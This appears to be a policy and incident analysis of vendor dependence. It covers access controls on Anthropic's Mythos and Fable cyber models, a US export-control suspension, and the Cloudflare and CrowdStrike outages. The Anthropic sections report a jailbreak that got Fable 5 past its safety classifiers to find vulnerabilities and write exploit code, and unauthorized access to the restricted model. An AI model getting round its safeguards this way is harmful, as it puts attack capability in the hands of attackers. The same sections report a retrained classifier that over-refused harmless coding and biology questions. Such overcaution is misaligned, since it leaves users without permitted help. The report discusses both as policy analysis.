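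By then the power to choose members had become valuable in itself. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Others got in without authorization. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and kept using it regularly.

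### OpenAI's version

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises clear criteria and automated identity checks, and objects to any attempt to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

The two companies' practices were closer than this suggests. Most of OpenAI's approved users got existing models with fewer refusals. OpenAI at first gave the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can analyse compiled software without its source code, only to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted. OpenAI also had less reason to restrict access if its model was less dangerous, and Anthropic said at the time that Mythos Preview scored higher than any other model on a range of coding tests.

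Still, rejected applicants can use published criteria to challenge a decision, which they can't do with an invitation list. By October, Anthropic had switched to published criteria too.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public. It used classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch each exchange) to block risky cybersecurity requests and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. Anthropic presumably saw no contradiction, because Fable 5 was supposed to withhold the dangerous capabilities.

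The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

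Anthropic cut off all users, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Suppose ten engineers, one of them Canadian, share a tool that sends their requests to the model through a single company account. Anthropic would see the account but not which engineer sent each request.

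The government has published little of its reasoning, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026), a reposted news report, mentions a broader fear behind the shutdown, that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such systems.

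Officials had a reasonable case for acting on that. If the public model is the restricted model behind a filter, and somebody has got past the filter, officials can't immediately know how much of the restricted model's capability is exposed. A foreign intelligence service would need only an ordinary account to exploit the gap. Anthropic had also spent two months explaining how dangerous the underlying model was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

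Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing unusual. In its later tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

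The company ran these tests itself and stood to benefit from this result, but the tests are specific, and the government hasn't published anything that contradicts them. Export control also fits the stated problem badly, since a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. The Commerce Department may have used it simply because it already had that power.

### What stopped and what kept working

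Anthropic's older models stayed available, and some early members of Glasswing kept access to Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos among them. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received an invitation shortly before the shutdown, but *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* (Outlook Business) reported that it could no longer get access.

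Some customers may not have known they were affected. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could have Fable 5 embedded in sales platforms, coding tools or automated workflows, especially where software adopts the latest model automatically. For example, a wallet company's code-review tool could have switched to Fable 5 on the Tuesday, without anyone at the company choosing it, and stopped working on the Friday.

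Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories by Sunday evening. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150. Their main complaint was that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, and Stamos feared the order would set a precedent against American models doing any defensive research. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt gave companies less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

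The signatories also argued that other models could already do the same things. That weakens both the case for the ban and the complaint about it, because attackers and defenders could both use those other models. Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. The practical loss was probably modest, mostly lost time and confidence.

The shutdown is more useful as evidence of how quickly and widely access can be cut off. Every customer lost both models on the same evening, and none had done anything wrong or had a chance to object. If a rollup had been using Fable to screen transactions, its operators would have had to decide that Friday night whether to let all transactions through unscreened or stop the chain. An older model might have taken over, but only if someone had already connected it and tested its error rates.

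### How access came back

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated their access with the government.

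Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained with the government's help. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but admitted that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a request is flagged, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account, mentions users who found the returned model worse at coding and unwilling to answer basic questions about biology. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

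Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Yet when the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A company that has just lost its main product for 19 days may feel unable to refuse the next review, even if it is officially voluntary.

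Buying from two developers helps a customer when one has a technical fault, because the other might keep running, but it does much less against a decision by the government of the country where both are based. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If a customer split its work evenly between Anthropic and OpenAI, the Herfindahl index would be 0.5 for developers and 1 for the governments able to stop them.

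### Banks and protocols in the queue

Sims and colleagues found that four American banks besides JPMorganChase had access by 21 April: Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. Several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that had it. Some excluded banks asked whether JPMorgan had gained an unfair advantage. Others were calmer. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get in but that it was right to limit access for now.

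Britain was hardly better off three months later, although its own government had tested the model. In July, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the British operations of American lenders. Large British banks had no date for getting it. Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the finance ministry on AI, wanted Britain to build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Her colleague Rohit Dhawan suggested having financial regulators oversee AI developers as critical suppliers. Anthropic said it had begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the United States.

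Access to Mythos followed nationality and existing relationships at least as closely as need, even though a British bank and an American bank can run the same payment software and face the same thieves. This pattern matters, although banks without Mythos still have other defences and those with access still have to repair the flaws they find.

Crypto companies also waited for access. Payward, the parent of the exchange Kraken, announced on 17 August that it had joined Glasswing and received Mythos 5, more than four months after the programme began. Payward (2026) said it was admitted because the US government decided to open the model to American organisations that run critical infrastructure. It plans to scan its own systems and pass on flaws it finds in shared open-source code, which could help protocols without access to the model.

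However, an exchange is an ordinary company with offices and a security department, while a protocol such as Aave may have neither. Small teams in different countries write much of Ethereum's software. Anthropic planned for some of this by letting open-source maintainers apply through a separate programme. Still, Payward's admission is an example of how a crypto business gained access, and it provides little evidence of how a protocol would.

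### From an invitation list to three tiers

Anthropic widened access in August by putting Mythos 5 inside other products. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers of these products receive a suggested patch or a security alert and never prompt the model. A malicious customer therefore can't ask it for an attack. But if several security vendors build on Mythos, their customers all depend on Anthropic and on the US government's permission, possibly without knowing it.

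Later that month, more than 100 companies signed a public letter asking AI labs to give their best models to hospitals, infrastructure providers and similar organisations (The Irish Times, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, the companies best placed to do this.

In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to anyone who could meet published conditions. The terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

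| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

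All three include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each new application together with the US government.

This is a large improvement on April for protocol developers. An independent researcher or open-source maintainer can now apply on a paid personal plan and might get an answer in two days. But individuals must show a government identity document, and organisations must give a legal name, an address and a registration number. Many people in crypto work under pseudonyms, and a DAO may have no legal registration, so some maintainers of valuable code will be unable or unwilling to meet these requirements.

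Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so firms that audit protocols need a second approval to work for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. A DAO could therefore hire an approved auditor that runs Mythos and hands over a finished report, but it couldn't buy a product that let its members question the model about the protocol's code. Such a product would be the better way to keep some expertise in the community.

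### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Restricting access is worthwhile if defenders repair more flaws during the head start than they otherwise would before attackers find them. Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without good safeguards, so the head start was going to be short. The policy could still be worthwhile despite the early leak, because the handful of intruders was far smaller than the number of people who could have bought access to an unrestricted model.

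CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that by early June, partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version.

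Progress on other people's software was slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. It estimated that 6,202 of them were high or critical in severity. Independent reviewers had checked 1,752 of these, or about 28%, and confirmed more than 90% of the ones they checked. If the rest were equally reliable, the scan had found about 5,600 serious flaws, most of which no outsider had yet checked or repaired. Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to sort reports and to design and deploy patches.

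That bottleneck weakens the simplest argument for wider access. Suppose a volunteer project can repair ten flaws a month and already receives thirty reports. If more people used the model to scan the project's code, it would receive more reports but still repair only ten flaws a month. The backlog would grow, and more people would know about the unrepaired flaws.

The same figures are also a reason to widen access for people who own or maintain the code. Mozilla could repair what it found because it wrote the software and had staff who understood it. Claude Security, which then ran on the public model Opus 4.8, had helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That total isn't directly comparable with the Glasswing figures, which mostly count discoveries, but it shows that much repair work didn't need the restricted model.

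Early access also matters for protocols because they can be slow to fix. Aave's voters can take days to approve a change, and some blockchain programs can't be changed at all. If an attacker and a protocol's developers find the same flaw on the same day, the attacker will usually act first. The best policy for protocols would probably be to give their maintainers money for repairs and earlier access than everyone else. Anthropic's August fund of $35 million for open-source security is a step in that direction. However, it consists of Claude credits, which can help write patches but won't pay maintainers to review them.

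Some critics think the argument over access distracts from the weaknesses that make attacks so damaging. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while doing little about those weaknesses. The patching figures somewhat support the concern that the weaknesses will remain, but they cover only the programme's first two months.

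### The Pentagon's objection to a vendor's restrictions

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the US military over how far a vendor may limit a customer's use of its model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the history from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March he determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

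A federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the exclusion. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) attributed the central point to Hegseth, that the Pentagon doesn't have to depend on an AI supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

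On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. The exclusion was still in place in November. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the executive.

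The designation came five days after Anthropic refused the contract terms, so it may well have been a punishment. Even if it was, the argument about restrictions deserves attention, because a vendor that hosts a model can restrict or alter it after the customer has come to rely on it. A customer with lives at stake might reasonably refuse that arrangement, even from a vendor it likes. The Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's limits on Claude, but in June the Commerce Department wanted tighter restrictions, and it lifted its controls only after Anthropic had trained Fable's safeguards to block more.

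### Granting, withdrawing and changing

Different people may decide whether a customer gets a model, whether the customer can keep it, and how it behaves.

In April, Anthropic decided almost alone who got access. After the June order, it shared that power with the US government, which approved the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 and now helps review applicants for the top tier. Published criteria limit this power somewhat, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days or try OpenAI.

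Losing access to a model is more dangerous for a customer who has built something on it. In June the government ordered access withdrawn without giving detailed reasons, and Anthropic also withdrew it from people the order didn't cover. The terms of the October programme also let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The most effective protection is a tested replacement, such as an older model or trained staff. A contract that requires notice would help if the vendor decides to withdraw access, but not if a government orders it.

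The power to change a model's behaviour is the hardest for a customer to notice. When customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, it had the same name but refused different requests. Anthropic announced the change, but a customer that had measured Fable's errors in June would have had to measure them again. A protocol that gave such a model a role in its defences would need to repeat its tests after every update and keep the authority to disconnect the model if the results got worse.

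A customer could escape the last two powers by running a model on its own machines, if the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Nobody could then switch off or alter its copy remotely. But the customer would have to maintain the model itself and probably accept a weaker one. An attacker could also download the same weights and practise against them in private.

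## Cloudflare's bot detector and the outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detector runs only on Cloudflare's network, and the company replaces one of its input files every few minutes. At the other extreme, a model on a customer's own machines keeps running whatever its developer does. On 18 November 2025, a faulty version of Cloudflare's input file disrupted most of the network's main traffic for about three hours. The disruption was accidental, and no attacker or government order caused it.

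### Between a website and its visitors

The web runs on open protocols, and anyone can put a server online and publish a site. Public servers attract attacks and unwanted automated traffic, so many owners put Cloudflare in front of theirs. Cloudflare acts as a reverse proxy, receiving visitors' requests on a site's behalf. The main program on its machines, the core proxy, applies the customer's security settings to each request. If the request passes, Cloudflare returns a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the customer's server.

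Bot Management, a module of the core proxy, uses a machine-learning model to score every request by how likely it is to come from a person rather than a program. Site owners write rules that use the score. For example, a ticket seller might block low-scoring requests at the checkout to keep out resellers' bots. Cloudflare supplies and operates the data, the model and the product, and the customer decides only what to do with the score.

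According to W3Techs' daily survey, *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare*, 24.7% of all websites now use Cloudflare as a reverse proxy, or 84.4% of the sites whose reverse proxy the survey can identify. W3Techs (2025) put the nearest rival, Amazon CloudFront, at 1.6% of all websites at the end of 2025. Cloudflare's share alone brings the Herfindahl index for this market to at least 0.71, the concentration of a market with at most about 1.4 equal suppliers.

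The survey counts every site equally, and popular sites use Cloudflare's rivals more often. W3Techs' *Usage of Cloudflare as reverse proxy service broken down by ranking* (2026) puts Cloudflare's share at 63.4% among the top 1,000 sites whose proxy is known. The figures also include sites whose owners don't use the bot score in their rules, so they measure the reach of Cloudflare's network better than the reach of its bot detection model.

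### From a permission to a crash

The input file lists the model's features, the traits of a request that it uses to judge whether the sender is a bot. According to Cloudflare's same-day post-mortem (2025), a program built this file every five minutes by querying a database for a table's columns. The query named the table but not the database that held it. This had caused no problems before because the results had always included only one copy of the columns.

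Engineers were gradually changing the database's permissions so that one user's bad query couldn't affect others. The change also made a second set of tables with the same columns visible, so the query began returning duplicates.

The detector normally used about 60 features. To save time, the proxy reserved memory in advance for at most 200. The bad file exceeded that limit, the code didn't handle the resulting error, and the program crashed. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed 200.

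| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | The permission change goes live |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows its first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Two affected services bypass the failing proxy, and errors fall |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident of the cause, focus on restoring an earlier file |
| 14:24 | They stop new feature files from spreading |
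| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The introduction to the post-mortem puts the start at 11:20 instead of 11:28. An outside monitoring company, ThousandEyes (2025), saw failures from about 11:30 and found that they occurred when Bot Management tried to evaluate a request. The main disruption lasted until 14:30, or about three hours. In December Cloudflare gave the duration as two hours and ten minutes, which may be a mistake for three hours and ten minutes, the time from 11:20 to 14:30.

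Finding the cause took about two hours, longer than the repair. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, a pattern unusual for an internal error and more like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both. Others spent the first hour and a half working on a storage service that the fault had affected but that had not caused it.

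The fault lay in the system that built and delivered the model's input file, not in the model misclassifying people as bots. A perfectly accurate model would have failed in the same way. The delivery system could send a new file to Cloudflare's entire network within seconds, and CrowdStrike's update system could do the same for the computers it protects.

Cloudflare had a good reason to update its bot detector quickly, since the people who run bots keep changing their methods. But it released its ordinary software far more carefully, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with an automatic return to the old version if something went wrong. It released configuration files without these safeguards. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for reform, Cloudflare conceded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. If a ten-minute trial on a few machines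 had caught the bad file, the drawback would have been ten minutes of slightly outdated bot detection.

### Errors on some sites, false scores on others

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. On the new version, the software crashed and visitors saw an error page. On the old version, traffic kept flowing, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, while those whose rules ignored it were unaffected.

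The error pages were more disruptive than the false bot scores, but they were easier to notice. If a shop's security rule blocked visitors with low scores, a false score of zero for every visitor would have kept out nearly all its customers while the site still worked, and the blocks would have looked normal in its logs. A rollup that screens transactions could fail in the same way if its software treated a missing score as a sign of an attack. The shop's customers could return that afternoon, but borrowers who lost their collateral because of the failure couldn't get it back just by trying again later.

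The fault also affected products unrelated to bots. Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can log in to their internal applications, rejected most new logins until 13:05, though people already logged in could continue. Cloudflare's email product temporarily lost one of its sources of data on the reputation of senders' addresses, which made it less accurate at spotting spam.

ThousandEyes (2025) named X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. A business that had split its AI work between OpenAI and Anthropic as a precaution might have lost access to both because of a failure at Cloudflare, a supplier it had not chosen.

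### Leaving through the vendor's own controls

To bypass Cloudflare, a site owner changes the site's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that tells browsers which server to contact. If Cloudflare also runs the owner's DNS, the quickest way to make that change is through Cloudflare's dashboard. W3Techs (2026) found in January that 60% of the sites behind Cloudflare's proxy also used its DNS servers.

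The dashboard was mostly working on 18 November, but its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test of whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. From 11:30 to 13:10, most customers could get in only if they already had a session open or held an API token, a credential that lets software make changes without the login page. Logins failed again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the system.

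The lockout was a form of vendor lock-in that customers would not have found by comparing prices. An owner who had a contract with a second provider and staff who knew how to switch might still have been unable to reach the controls for switching. Cloudflare's own engineers had a similar problem in both the November and December outages, when the company's security systems kept some of them from the tools they needed for the repair.

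Several high-profile sites did bypass Cloudflare during a window of about eight hours, according to Aaron Turner of IANS Research, quoted by Krebs on Security (2025). That window was longer than the outage, so some sites presumably did not return to Cloudflare as soon as service was restored. While they bypassed Cloudflare, they lacked its firewall, which blocks common attacks such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) and the automated testing of stolen passwords.

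Turner thought some developers might have grown careless about such weaknesses because Cloudflare had always stopped the attacks first. He added that DNS changes are public, so a criminal watching a shop could see it drop its protection. One company he was working with had a huge increase in logged traffic and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. He didn't name a site that anyone had broken into, so it is unknown how much damage the exposure caused.

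These owners had to choose between leaving their site unreachable and running it without protection. A shop may well be better off going without a firewall for a few hours. A lending protocol should probably keep its site offline, since a thief might need only one transaction.

### The outage of 5 December

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare caused another outage while protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Its firewall holds part of each request in memory to inspect it, and engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in that amount from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that attacks couldn't get past it (Cloudflare, 2025). When they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, they switched the tool off using the system that changes the entire network within seconds.

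The order to switch it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years in the old version of the proxy. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, sites on that version that used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules returned errors. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. After the November outage, the company had begun reforms that it believed would have lessened the impact, but it hadn't finished them.

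This outage did not involve a machine-learning model, but it is still relevant because any vendor rushing to block a new attack has the same incentive to skip its own checks.

The new version of the proxy, which crashed in November, was unaffected in December. Cloudflare was running two versions only because it was partway through replacing the old one, and the overlap spared some customers each time. That benefit will presumably disappear once everyone is on the new version.

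### The reforms and the record through 2026

Cloudflare planned to release configuration changes gradually, make each product fail less destructively, and remove the dependencies that had kept staff and customers from its controls. On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) declared the work complete. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it in stages, monitors the results and reverses it if they look bad. Cloudflare predicts that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The prediction is believable because a staged release can limit the damage from a bug that nobody has thought of.

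If a bad file gets through, the proxy should now keep using the last good one. If it has no good file, Bot Management will fail open. Cloudflare's teams made this choice separately for each product, and so decided how the defences of about a quarter of all websites behave during a fault. In December the company said some services would probably let customers choose for themselves, but it didn't mention this option in its May announcement.

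The company also built backup ways for its own engineers to reach 18 important internal services, and rehearsed using them in April with more than 200 staff. The announcement describes no equivalent for customers stuck at the dashboard's login page.

The reforms caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to other networks so that traffic can reach those addresses. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers were automating the risky manual removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted announced. The new program was supposed to request a list of the blocks awaiting removal, but its request was badly formed, so it received a list of all blocks and began deleting them.

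An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. The engineer had time to step in because the program withdrew them gradually. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter. The blog Surfing Complexity called it ironic that a reliability measure contributed to an outage, and noted that the impact seemed smaller than in Cloudflare's earlier incidents.

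Customers again depended on Cloudflare's controls to recover. Cloudflare advised them to use the dashboard to announce their addresses again, and some did. Laravel (2026), whose cloud service hosts other companies' applications, tried at about 19:40 but couldn't, because its addresses were in a locked state that only Cloudflare could release. The applications kept running normally, but users couldn't reach them for about three and a quarter hours. Laravel had backups for much of its infrastructure but not for announcing its addresses, and it has since made that a priority.

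Nothing on the scale of November 2025 seems to have happened since. Cloudflare's *Post-Mortem* page listed no later global outage as of summer 2026, though it left out the February outage. The problems reported in November 2026 were smaller. outages.live's *Firewall Configuration Delay* (2026) records slow updates to some customers' blocking rules on the 25th. The next day, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026), the dashboard partly failed, so some site owners may have been unable to change their settings, but stored pages and security features kept working.

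Cloudflare doesn't appear to have lost its position because of the outages. Its share of all websites rose from 20.9% on 30 December 2025 to 23.9% on 16 July 2026, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). New customers may have been impressed by its unusually frank post-mortems, or may have decided that a few hours of downtime a year cost less than defending a site themselves, which is probably true for a small site.

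## CrowdStrike's faulty update and what customers did next

CrowdStrike also kept growing after an outage, and its outage did far more damage than Cloudflare's. On 19 July 2024 the company, which sells computer security software, sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most customers stayed, which could be a sign of lock-in, but they may also have had good reasons to stay.

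### A guard in the core of the system

Endpoint security software protects individual machines, such as laptops, servers and check-in kiosks, rather than the network between them. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each machine. The sensor monitors other programs and stops any whose behavior resembles an attack.

Most programs run in user mode, where the operating system limits what they can access and a crash closes only that program. Part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that from the kernel the sensor can see each new process and each change to a file, and can block malware before it reaches the disk. The sensor also loads early in the startup sequence so that malware can't start first. But Windows can't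 safely continue after a serious error in the kernel, so it stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the program itself, including its AI models, as ordinary software updates after long testing, and customers could stay a version or two behind. Because attackers change their methods faster than the company can release new software, it sent detection rules for new attack techniques to every machine automatically, and customers could not control when they arrived.

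The faulty file contained rules of this second kind, which CrowdStrike says its engineers write and which it says are separate from its AI models. The case is therefore evidence about how vendors deliver updates to AI security products, and only weak evidence about how often the AI is wrong. But a vendor that retrained its models every day would have to send the new versions through something like the fast channel.

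### Twenty inputs and a twenty-first field

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Each new rule could test 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor's code mistakenly supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed the error for five months because every rule until then had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look for a value there. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard in that field.

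On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release approved this rule because it was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values. The sensor supplied only 20, so its attempt to read the 21st went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

A bounds check, code that stops a program from reading past the end of a list, would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added one six days later. Running the new rules on a single Windows machine would presumably have exposed the fault. The company had tested the first rule of this type that way, but relied on the checking program for later ones.

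Outside certification didn't catch the problem either. Microsoft's hardware lab programme requires tests of each new version of the sensor, and CrowdStrike runs them with the rule files current at the time. The company can then send new rule files to the certified software, because it classes them as configuration data, not code. A protocol that paid for an audit of an AI screener would have the same gap if the vendor could later change the screener's rules or input files.

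### A quick reversal and a slow repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Any Windows machine that had a recent version of the sensor and was online during those 78 minutes could receive it. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that other people depend on, such as airlines, banks and hospitals.

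Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. Because the sensor loads early in startup, many of them crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a recovery mode, delete the file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key.

If a hospital group had 6,000 crashed machines and 20 technicians, and each repair took 15 minutes, the technicians would need 75 hours without a break to fix them all. CrowdStrike said that by 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

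Cloudflare could repair its own network centrally in about three hours. CrowdStrike would normally have sent a repair through its sensor, but the sensor was the component that had failed. A protocol's operators should probably ask any vendor whether they could still remove its software if that software stopped their machines from starting.

Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated that the failure cost America's Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in direct losses. The estimate leaves out Microsoft, smaller companies, most public bodies and the rest of the world, so the total was presumably higher. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the losses it counted. Because the $5.4 billion figure comes from a model rather than companies' accounts, it is a better guide to the scale of the losses than to the exact amount.

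### Staged releases and the move out of the kernel

CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages. It sends them first to a small test group, then to larger and larger groups of machines called rings, waiting at each ring to check for crashes or false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

If the first ring had held 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That is a large benefit for a few hours' delay. But the benefit depends on someone noticing the fault, which is easy when machines crash and much harder when a new rule misses an attack. An intruder's update that did nothing for a month could pass through every ring undetected.

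Giving customers control over timing creates another problem, because each cautious customer would like others to go first. If they all wait, the new rules run only in the company's own tests, and the delay exposes customers to attackers without revealing any faults. A staged rollout therefore needs some customers to accept the rules early, perhaps in return for a lower price.

Microsoft has worked to limit the damage that one security vendor's error can do to Windows. In July 2025 it gave vendors, including CrowdStrike, a private preview of a platform that lets their products run in user mode, outside the kernel. It also began requiring vendors in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually, and added a way for machines that fail to boot to download a repair. Microsoft doesn't appear to have closed the kernel to security vendors since then, so kernel-mode and user-mode products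 are probably both still in use in 2026. CrowdStrike had warned in 2024 that significant work remained before a strong security product could do without the kernel entirely.

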